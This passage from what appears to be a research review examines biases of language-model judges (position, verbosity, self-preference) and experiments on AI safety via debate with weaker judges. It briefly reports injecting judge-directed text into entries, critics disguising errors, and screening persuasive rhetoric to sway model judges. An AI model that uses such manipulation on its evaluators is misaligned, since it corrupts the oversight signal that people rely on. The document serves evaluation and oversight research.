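Norman and colleagues found position biases on MT-Bench ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If Qwen 3 8B judged contests between two equal models and one of them always had the favoured position, that model would win about 69% of the contests and finish some 140 rating points ahead. This lead is nearly as large as the gap between the contestants in the first worked example. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the lead would be about one point.

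Order usually matters more when the material is harder. Among the 16 judges tested for consistency, the median flip rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench, the harder set. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% to 38%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in seven of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models' rates may be different with reasoning on.

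One test found almost no verbosity bias, but it related verdicts to raw length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) separates length from elaboration. Fifteen judges compared entries whose level of detail the researchers had set independently of quality. Judges from several families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemini and DeepSeek, favoured the more elaborate entries, although obvious filler counted against an entry. The strength estimates resulting from these judges' verdicts correlated with verbosity at 0.22 to 0.49. A contestant can therefore gain from entries that look more substantial, even where padding does not help.

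People may also prefer longer answers, sometimes with good reason, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, subtracts the human preference for the longer answer from the judge's. Without a human baseline, a test can count a reasonable preference for thorough answers as bias.

### Whether judges favour their own answers

The judge in these tournaments is often a contestant or comes from the same developer as one. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang et al., 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers chosen to be equal in quality, so that any preference for the judge's own answer counted as bias. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine marked them down and three showed no measurable effect. On a scale where zero means no bias, the results ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Tech Times'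 *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a press account of the study, more capable models were no less biased, and in some comparisons they were more biased.

Earlier studies probably overstated judges' preference for their own answers. A judge that can't tell which answer is right will vote partly at random, and some of those votes will go to its own wrong answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this in reproductions of four well-known studies. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also reports that judges showed no detectable preference for their own model's text.

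Other studies still find that model judges favour their own answers, particularly when there is no simple way to check them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers. Every judge favoured its own answer, ranking it 1.22 places higher on average than the other judges did. This slightly overstates the bias, since judges that move their own answers up push everyone else's down. The margins between good contestants were much smaller, with GPT-5.6 Sol at an average rank of 4.30 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. A shift of 1.22 places in one of eight votes moves an average by about 0.15, enough to reverse those two. The biases partly cancelled because every contestant was also a judge, but they would not if only some contestants had a vote.

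*PRIMEAPE* compares each judge with human labels and with six unrelated judges, and finds self-preference in most pairings of a judge with a related model. In *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, judges were also more lenient towards responses from models in their own family, but this did not substantially change how the models compared.

Self-preference appears to vary in both size and direction from judge to judge, so an organiser has to measure it for the judge in use. Choosing a judge unrelated to the contestants avoids most of the problem, but an organiser cannot always tell which models are related. Tech Times describes "preference leakage", in which a contestant trained on text from the judge or a related model picks up a style that the judge rewards. Most developers do not disclose enough about their training data for an organiser to rule this out.

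### How well the usual remedies work

Counting a win only when the judge prefers the same answer in both orders of presentation deals with position bias, but it doubles the number of verdicts needed and produces many draws. It has no effect on a preference for elaborate answers or for a particular contestant, because changing the order doesn't change the answers or which model wrote them.

Repeating a verdict has a different weakness, because it strengthens whatever the judge already tends to do. If a judge picks the better of two entries 60% of the time, a majority of 11 independent verdicts will be right 75% of the time. But if the judge is biased on that pair and picks the better entry only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 25% of the time.

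When Haldar and Hockenmaier had three models check summaries for factual consistency, taking the majority answer from three runs improved balanced accuracy by a modest 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning off random sampling left accuracy slightly below that of an average single run with sampling. In Yagubyan's tests, however, turning it off by setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other.

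Explicit criteria help somewhat more. Feng and colleagues suspected that judges change their standards from one pair of answers to the next, so they had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair. This reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1%. Yang and colleagues had a judge rate several dimensions separately, which cut self-preference by about 31.5%, according to Tech Times. But *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that self-preference persisted even with explicit rubrics.

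The wording of the judge's instructions also needs testing. In Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority winner in 5 of 20 cases. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) told small judge models to be lenient. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points, while Qwen 3 14B's barely changed.

Hiding the contestants' names takes little effort and removes one source of error. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites a study in which labelling an answer as the judge's own was enough to change its score. But judges can still be biased when names are hidden. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* reports a bias that knowledge of the author did not explain, and the study of rubrics found stronger self-preference where the judge recognised its own text. Familiarity may also contribute, since judges tend to give higher scores to text they find predictable,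 whoever wrote it. Removing that effect would mean rewriting the entries, which could change their quality.

### Juries of models

A jury takes the majority verdict of several judges. Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small open models that marked answers as correct or incorrect using a reference answer. They formed all ten possible juries of three from the five most accurate models. The best jury was right in 89.61% of cases and the best single judge in 89.55%. The difference of 0.06 percentage points is about half the standard error of either figure.

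If the three members of the best jury had made their mistakes independently, their majority would have been right about 97% of the time. They gained almost nothing because they mostly failed on the same cases. The paper gives a formula for this. For K judges with error rate e and an average correlation r between their errors,

variance of the average vote = e(1 − e) / K × [1 + (K − 1)r].

Using three judges cuts the variance to a third if their errors are independent (r = 0) and leaves it unchanged if their errors are identical (r = 1). A few of the shared mistakes may be faults in the program that checked the answers, which Laddha and colleagues acknowledge is imperfect.

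Feng and colleagues found similarly small gains in consistency from using juries. On the harder answers, the best of three strong models was inconsistent on 25.0% of pairs, and a jury of all three was inconsistent on 24.5%. With a jury of weaker models, the share fell from 41.5% to 40.0%.

Letting the judges discuss the case usually made their verdicts worse. In Laddha and colleagues' study, the best jury of different models that debated before voting was right 84.5% of the time, 3.3 percentage points less than its strongest member alone. They suggest that a confident judge with the wrong verdict can persuade one that had it right. Feng and colleagues had several copies of one model discuss the answers in different roles. For a small Qwen model, this raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 13% to 33% on the easier answers, but a larger Qwen model became more consistent on the harder ones.

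Juries are more useful against a bias that only one member has than against one that all members share. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, uses judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that also compete as translators. After allowing for quality, the study found that self-preference raised a single judge's score by at most about 0.034 on the harder material. At most one of the three judges is ever the contestant, so the jury's average moved by only about 0.01. The study could not detect a bias common to all three judges, such as a liking for phrases typical of language models, and a vote would not remove it. Such shared preferences may be common. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* cites research on web content in which 79% to 84% of the preference rules learned for Gemini, GPT and Claude were shared.

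### What organisers can do

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reports that text addressed to the judge within an entry can change the verdict. Organisers can forbid such text and have someone other than the judge check the entries, starting with those that produced unexpected results.

Before the tournament, organizers can vet a model judge with the checklist that Norman and colleagues recommend. It calls for a chance-corrected measure of agreement, verdicts with the entries shown in both orders, at least three runs, and two benchmarks, one based on human preference and one on correctness. This excludes poor judges but doesn't catch errors confined to one contestant's entries.

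The ranking formula can also account for a judge's known biases. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* estimates how elaboration and position affect the verdicts, along with the contestants' strengths. For several biased but otherwise competent judges, this identified more of the truly best entries. The method works only if elaboration varies separately from quality. If one contestant always writes elaborate answers and another never does, it is impossible to tell from the verdicts alone whether the first wins because its answers are better or because they are elaborate.

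The most direct check is an audit that counts errors separately for each contestant. Organisers draw 100 contests between A and B at random, establish who deserved to win each one, and count how many deserved wins the judge denied to each side. The random judge in the first worked example would deny A about 14 of its 70 deserved wins and B about 6 of its 30, which is 20% for both. The biased judge in the second would deny A none of its 45 and B about 11 of its 55. Counting false wins instead would make the random judge look biased towards B despite its equal error rates, because about 14 of B's 38 recorded wins would be false but only about 6 of A's 62.

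The audit also makes it possible to correct A's win rate. The biased judge credits A with all of its deserved wins and 20% of its deserved losses, so A's true win rate is (0.56 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.45, which puts B back in the lead. Most of the work is in finding out who deserved to win. Where no answer key exists, people have to decide, and the graduate students in the study by Feng and colleagues took an average of 10.4 minutes over each pair of closely matched answers. At that rate, one person would need about 17 hours to judge 100 contests, and a second opinion on each would double the time.

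## Debates over questions with a known answer, judged by a weaker model

Unlike a competitive round, a debate over a factual question or a piece of code can have a correct winner known in advance. Researchers use such questions to test whether an argument between two models helps a judge less capable than either of them. This matters for AI safety because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings stop being useful once people can't tell good answers from bad ones.

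Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. As *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes it, two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is correct. The central assumption is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, the debater with the correct answer has an advantage, and a judge can reach the right verdict on a question it couldn't have answered alone. Developers could also use the verdicts as a training signal, which would give debaters many more chances to find the judge's weaknesses.

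Experimenters choose a weak judge because that is the situation the method is meant for, and they keep the known answers from it.

### Debate and consultancy

Studies usually compare debate with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in 2023. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer in half of the cases and a wrong one in the rest. Consultancy stands in for ordinary human feedback, where the rater sees only the model's argument for its answer.

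Suppose that a judge believes a consultant with the correct answer with probability a, and one with a wrong answer with probability b. Then

accuracy in consultancy = (a + 1 − b) / 2.

Suppose a consultant argues for the correct answer half the time. A judge that accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time when it is correct and 40% of the time when it is wrong is right 75% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive and these rates rise to 98% and 70%, the judge's accuracy falls to 64%. If the consultant always convinces the judge, accuracy is 50%. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so the judge's accuracy can rise if the side with the correct answer improves more.

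### When only the debaters can read the source

The best-known evidence for debate comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Its debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not, and they argued over two possible answers to a question about it. They wrote three rounds of arguments and could quote the story. A program marked quotations as verified if they matched the text. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

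| Help given to the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

With a consultant, the model judge did little better than if it had believed everything it read. A model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between a judge with no help and one with the full text. With every kind of help, the human judges did better than the model, but they were not typical crowd workers, because the researchers recruited 30 people and kept 21 after a test, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts.

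The researchers also varied how persuasive the models were, for instance by having a model write up to 16 arguments and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. Verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. In a tournament among 20 versions of the debaters, each debater won more often when it argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters, which may explain why persuasiveness improved accuracy in debates.

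However, these judges had an unusual amount to gain from listening because they couldn't see the text that contained the answer. The program checked quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but couldn't pass off invented quotations as verified. Some of the gain may therefore have come from giving the judges evidence they lacked rather than from helping them reason.

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, with weak models judging strong ones in mathematics, coding, logic and questions that combined images with text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller in these tests. According to Carro and colleagues, when the judge had the same material as the debaters, debate didn't consistently do better than asking the judge directly for the answer. It could reduce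 accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that already sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. The judge had to decide whether the answer was correct. The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, which have hidden tests for checking a program, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact output grid.

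One model, the proposer, wrote an answer and defended it. A second copy of the same model, the critic, chose whether to argue for or against it. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. Neither model had to argue for an answer it judged wrong, which makes consultancy a fairer comparison than when experimenters assign the consultant a false answer half of the time. The critic was also more like a second examiner than an opponent, because both models could win if the answer was correct and the critic agreed with it.

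The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1. For one kind of verdict,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the average of F1 for "correct" and F1 for "incorrect". They preferred it to accuracy because most proposed answers were right. In one of their pairings about 74% were, so a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

The experiment used five pairs of debater and judge. The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, on a 100-point scale, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was right.

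| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate (95% interval) | Checked in consultancy | Checked in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
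| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges. For the last two, the experiment was large enough to rule out a big improvement but could have missed an improvement of three to five points.

For the first pair, the 14-point gain in macro-F1 corresponds to a smaller gain in accuracy, from 80.5% to 87.9%, based on the error counts. Almost all of the gain came from rejecting more wrong programs. The judge caught about 39% of them in consultancy and 67% in debate, while rejecting correct programs about as often in both. The other two judges that benefited also approved fewer wrong answers, with little change in how many correct ones they rejected. If a developer uses the verdicts to reward a model, this improvement is more useful than rejecting fewer correct answers, because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for producing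 it.

The size of the gain also depended on how well the judge did without a critic. The original instructions told the first judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify the answer itself. With simpler instructions, its macro-F1 in consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, which cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3. Replacing the first judge with the larger Qwen model under the original instructions cut the lead to 3.3 points. With both changes, debate led by only 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate's macro-F1 stayed between 0.833 and 0.847 throughout, so its lead shrank because consultancy improved.

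Giving the judge a second independent consultant, with its own answer, did not help the way adding a critic did. Compared with using one consultant, the larger Qwen pair showed no significant improvement and the smaller pair did 5.6 points worse.

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it has a "usable advantage". This means that the critic must tell correct answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

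In one programming task, for example, the program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its subtrees, or report that no such tree existed. Without a critic, the larger Qwen pair's judge ran through the examples in the problem and one trivial case, then approved a faulty program. When a critic took part, it pointed out that the program's minimum total was too low. A tree with three nodes has a total of at least five, but the program accepted a total of three. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tried an input that neither debater had used and rejected the program.

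The gpt-oss judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. The critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero, although it misstated what the program would print. The judge claimed that the code had a special case for zero, which it did not, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Both parts of the proposed condition held for the three pairs that benefited from a critic and failed for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the smaller Qwen critic was only 0.7 points better. These judges also checked less when a critic was present, as the table shows. The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone doesn't explain why only three pairs benefited.

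Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both parts failed in the same two pairs, so the results can't show whether either part would be enough by itself. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so general ability could explain the pattern. The checking rates are also uncertain, because a version of Claude Opus labelled the judges' behaviour from the transcripts and no person tested how reliable its labels were. The difference between 82% and 31% for gpt-oss is probably too large to be a labelling error, but the perfect scores for Claude Opus 4.5 come from a labeller in the same model family.

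An organiser who meets the first condition has a critic that is better than the judge, and could make that critic the judge instead. For the larger Qwen pair, the critic's macro-F1 on its own, calculated from the published error counts, is about 0.86, slightly above the 0.83 of the judge that heard the full debate. The argument for keeping the weaker judge is that the organiser may trust it more. In a contest, the critic would have a stake in the verdict, and its ability to spot errors would also help it to disguise them. Elasky and colleagues did not test this, because their critic was free to agree.

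The later speeches made no measurable difference to the judges' accuracy. In the three pairs that benefited, judges that read only the critic's opening gave the same verdict as those that read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the larger Qwen pair, stopping after the opening cut the text per task by about half. In the smaller Qwen pair, the later speeches changed 104 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection, but did not make the judge more accurate. Rebuttals may still matter more when both sides must defend assigned positions, or when a debater conceals a weakness that only further questioning would expose.

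Errors in the answer key can distort the results of these experiments. In earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate appeared to raise the share of wrong programs the judge approved from 30%, when it saw only the answer, to 90%. They traced the increase to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. From 1 to 10 January there are ten such dates, but the test required nine, so both debaters' correct programs failed and the judge's approval was counted as a mistake. A mostly automated review later flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

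### People and models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on questions where the judge had no text or program to check. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing statements on ten scientific and technical subjects, such as supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. No domain expert checked the statements. The study counts as true at least one statement that is open to dispute, which is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs.

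The 507 human judges came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and each judged a single debate or consultancy. They first said what they believed about the general subject, for example whether anyone had built a working supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements, read the arguments and chose again. About half began with a false general belief, which made the false specific statement seem more plausible.

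The headline result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people in the main debate condition. Nineteen of them switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. Among the 80 people who heard a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with 16 switching to the correct statement and 18 away from it. Yet the consultant raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger increase than debate produced (58 to 68).

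The 16-point gain is probably too high. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and answered individually before taking part in group discussions. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one condition and 4 in the other, and neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these people, 58 switched to the correct statement and 25 switched away from it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The combined results are therefore stronger evidence that debate helped people than the 16-point gain alone, but they show a smaller effect.

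Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 67%, so the result is compatible with guessing, though Carro and colleagues take it as a sign that the benefit carried over.

The model judges read the same debates. In the table, none of the models had instructions to hold a particular belief.

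| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People (main debate condition) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After debate, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and only Gemma 3 4B got significantly worse. Claude Sonnet 4's fall of about six points could be due to chance, but its fall after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, was significant.

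Debate improved people's accuracy more than any model's, but the commercial models were far more accurate before and after it. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the least accurate of them after debate, scored 21 points higher than the people. An organiser who only wanted correct verdicts on these questions would get more of them by asking one of these models without a debate than by showing the debate to an average participant. The commercial models had less room to improve because they started out more accurate. Debate removed 37% of GPT-5.2's errors and 28% of the people's, so GPT-5.2 benefited more by that measure.

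The models' high scores may be weak evidence of how well they judge arguments, because the facts were probably in their training data. If a judge already knows the answer, debate can only make it less accurate, by persuading it otherwise. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which fits the much larger gains in the experiment with hidden stories. This may also help explain why their human judges reached only 57.6% accuracy, compared with 88% in the earlier experiment. The earlier judges had passed a selection test and could rely on verified quotations, while the Prolific participants had only the claims of two equally fluent debaters to go on.

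Much of the decline in the small models is due to position bias. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma 3 4B was right 67.7% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The two sides wrote each round simultaneously, and the small models favoured whichever side appeared first. In competitive debates with alternating speeches, by contrast, model judges tended to favour the last speaker.

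### Judges with an assigned belief

Because the model judges could already answer so many of the questions correctly, Carro and colleagues also instructed half of them to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one, and asked them to revise it if the debate provided strong enough reasons. This lowered their accuracy before the debate to about 50%, close to that of the human judges.

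The average results combine opposite effects in the half of cases where the judge was given a true belief and the half where it was given a false one. With debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, so debate pushed the model further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Consultancy did the reverse, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. One would expect this if the judge tended to follow the only adviser it heard, whichever side that adviser took.

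Overall accuracy rose significantly for two other models, from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.2, which had improved without an assigned belief, barely changed overall. Its accuracy became almost perfect when it was assigned the true belief but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% when it was assigned the false one.

People who started with a false belief were easier to correct than models were. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, while the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that improved most from a false belief, rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. But the comparison is weak because the people actually held the belief, whereas the models had been told to adopt it. A model that keeps defending a false claim may be following its instructions, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that asking a model both to hold a view and to revise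 it could confuse it.

Other ways of giving three small open models a belief included descriptions of a fictional character and direct changes to the models' internal activity. Debate didn't significantly improve accuracy with any of them.

### Juries of people and panels of models

A jury could protect against a debater who has learned to exploit one judge. To test this with people, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from participants who had already judged the same debate. The members never met. The researchers counted the members' individual answers as votes, first with equal weight and then weighted by confidence. With weighting, one person with a confidence of 90 outvotes two with a confidence of 40 each.

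Simple majority voting was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighted voting was right in 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the highest accuracy of any human condition. Both gains were significant, but after the debate the two methods differed by only two groups out of 72, too few to show that weighting helped.

Most of the improvement came from the debate, and less from voting. Simple voting achieved almost exactly the 62.8% accuracy expected from a majority of three jurors who make their mistakes independently and are each right 58.6% of the time, the average for the 324 people above.

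Discussion did not significantly improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read the debate and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator present. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person exchanged messages with two models that argued for opposite statements, and accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant. Collecting the votes separately is cheaper for an organiser and apparently just as accurate.

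The model panels had three or seven members with assigned beliefs, and in half of the panels, members with the true belief outnumbered the others by one. No method produced a significant overall gain. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, voting raised accuracy from 50.5% to 53.8%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 52.5% to 55.3%. Using seven copies did not help significantly.

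These averages mostly reflect how the researchers built the panels. After the debate, the majority vote of a three-member panel was right 95.5% of the time when two members were assigned the true belief and 12.1% of the time when two were assigned the false one. Voting can't correct a mistake that most members share. Weighting votes by confidence couldn't reliably correct it either, because the models were more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, whether or not those answers were correct.

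Forcing the three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0% after the discussion, partly because the researchers counted the 4.1% of groups that failed to agree as wrong. In the discussions that required agreement, 54% of members in the minority changed their answer, compared with 5% of those in the majority.

Mixed panels gave a more promising result. Accuracy for seven judges drawn from five models fell from 61.3% to 58.3% after the debate, then rose to 64.3% after the judges discussed it. The improvement from discussion was significant, but the gain over the whole procedure was only three points. The researchers also gave these judges different fictional identities, so it is impossible to tell whether the variety of models or of identities helped. They did not test whether a simple vote of the mixed panels would have done as well.

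## Detective-story debates and the effect of persuasive style

Debate is meant to give an advantage to the side that is right, but a debater who can win votes through wording alone weakens that advantage. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how much style affects people's verdicts, using 68 debates between language models about four short detective stories with known culprits.

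In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had wrongly blamed. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. One side correctly accused Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. The human judges read only the debate, not the story.

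Each side gave three speeches: a statement of the facts, an argument and a rebuttal. Every story had one plain debate and 16 altered versions. In each altered version, a model used one of four techniques to rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal, and the other side's speeches stayed the same.

### Separating influence from correctness

The rewritten side accused the culprit in half of the rewritten debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. This made it possible to distinguish persuasive techniques from confusing ones. A persuasive technique raises accuracy when it supports the truth and lowers it when it supports the falsehood, while a confusing one lowers accuracy in both cases. If the researchers had rewritten only the false accusations, a fall in accuracy could have had either cause.

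The measure of influence ignores who was right. If A is the side that speaks first, then

shift = ½ × [share choosing A when A is rewritten − share choosing A when B is rewritten].

People chose A in 66.9% of cases when A was rewritten and 49.7% when B was. The shift due to rewriting is half the difference, or 8.6 percentage points, because a general preference for A appears in both shares and cancels out. The rewritten side won about 59% of the verdicts, compared with the 50% expected if rewriting had no effect.

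Overall accuracy does not show this effect, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Calculated from the published counts, people's accuracy was 51% in the plain debates and 52% in the rewritten ones.

### Verdicts from 369 people

The participants came from Prolific, judged one debate each and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The 95% interval for the overall shift runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, so the shift is unlikely to be due to chance. The table shows the shift for each technique in percentage points.

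| Technique | Change to the rewritten side | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Treats one early fact as the standard for weighing everything else | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | Relies on faulty reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Puts ordinary facts into legal or forensic language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Length | Adds a second reason with supporting facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

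No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself, since only 72 to 76 people judged each one, and the differences between techniques could easily be due to chance. The estimate for length also doesn't measure style alone, because the longer version contained an extra argument, and giving weight to that argument isn't necessarily a mistake.

Rewriting a case helped only the second speaker. In the plain debates, 70.8% of people chose the first speaker. Rewriting the second speaker's case cut that share to 49.7%, but rewriting the first speaker's case did not raise it above the plain-debate level (66.9%). The difference may be due to chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates, or the first speaker may have had little left to gain.

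Two features of the design limit what the result can show about debate as a safety method. All the debates come from four stories, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty about how well the techniques would work on other material. The opponents also never responded to the rhetoric, because their speeches were the same as in the plain version. Liu and colleagues conclude that style influences verdicts even when the other side can reply, but the experiment doesn't test whether it would have helped for an opponent to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon.

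People were poor at judging their own reliability. Those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Confident people also chose the rewritten side slightly more often, although the evidence for this is weak. Neither experience of judging debates nor familiarity with the technique in use reliably protected people from it.

Only 30% of people correctly identified the rewritten side. About 55% reported biased argument in the rewritten debates, compared with 49% in the plain ones. Those who identified the rewritten side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%). Recognising the rhetoric may have helped them resist it, but they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. Those who identified the rewritten side were no more accurate than the others,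 which is unsurprising because that side was right half of the time.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an effect of speaking order, but that side spoke first in every debate on two of the stories and second in every debate on the other two. The gap could therefore arise because the two stories where it spoke first were easier. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% on those two stories and 29% and 51% on the others.

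### How the debates were selected

Before recruiting people, the researchers showed every debate to six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4. They kept a rewritten debate only if at least one model changed its verdict in favour of the rewritten side and none changed against it. If a debate failed, they generated a new version.

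The models look easy to sway partly because the rule required at least one verdict to change in each of the 64 debates, which guarantees a shift of almost 17 points whatever the true effect. Of their 384 verdicts on the rewritten debates, 97 differ from their verdicts on the plain versions, all in favour of the rewritten side. That is a shift of 25 points on the measure used for people.

Some debates could also have passed by chance. Suppose the models split three to three on a plain debate, and each has a 10% chance of changing its verdict for reasons unrelated to the rewriting. The chance that at least one of three changes towards the rewritten side is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.27, and the chance that none of the other three changes away from it is 0.9³ = 0.73. A rewriting that had no effect would then pass about 20% of the time, and the researchers could keep generating versions until one passed. The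 corpus therefore can't show how often rhetoric sways model judges in general.

The human result is more reliable because people took no part in selecting the debates. The 8.6-point figure is a reasonable estimate for these debates, but it may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, which nobody has screened for its power to change a verdict. However, a contestant could do the same screening by trying several versions of a speech on a model and submitting the one that worked. The selected debates may be a more realistic test of that situation.

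The models differed widely in how often their verdicts moved towards the rewritten side. Of the 32 rewritten debates in which each model's verdict could have moved that way, it did so in 24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23 for GPT-5.4 and only 4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. These differences are more informative than the average because the rule did not require any particular model's verdicts to move, but they still depend on each model's verdicts on just four plain debates.

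This is the only experiment described here in which people and models judged the same manipulated material. The researchers had planned to test whether the two groups differed but left that analysis out. The published verdicts aren't enough to tell, because the researchers selected the debates according to how the models reacted to them. A fair comparison would use unscreened debates, or debates screened with different models from the ones being tested.

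The selection rule did not apply to the four plain debates, so they allow a comparison between people and models. People were right 51% of the time and the models 54% (13 of 24 verdicts). People chose the first speaker 71% of the time and the models 38%, but four debates are too few to establish that people and models favour different speaking positions.

### Persuasive sentences in graded answers

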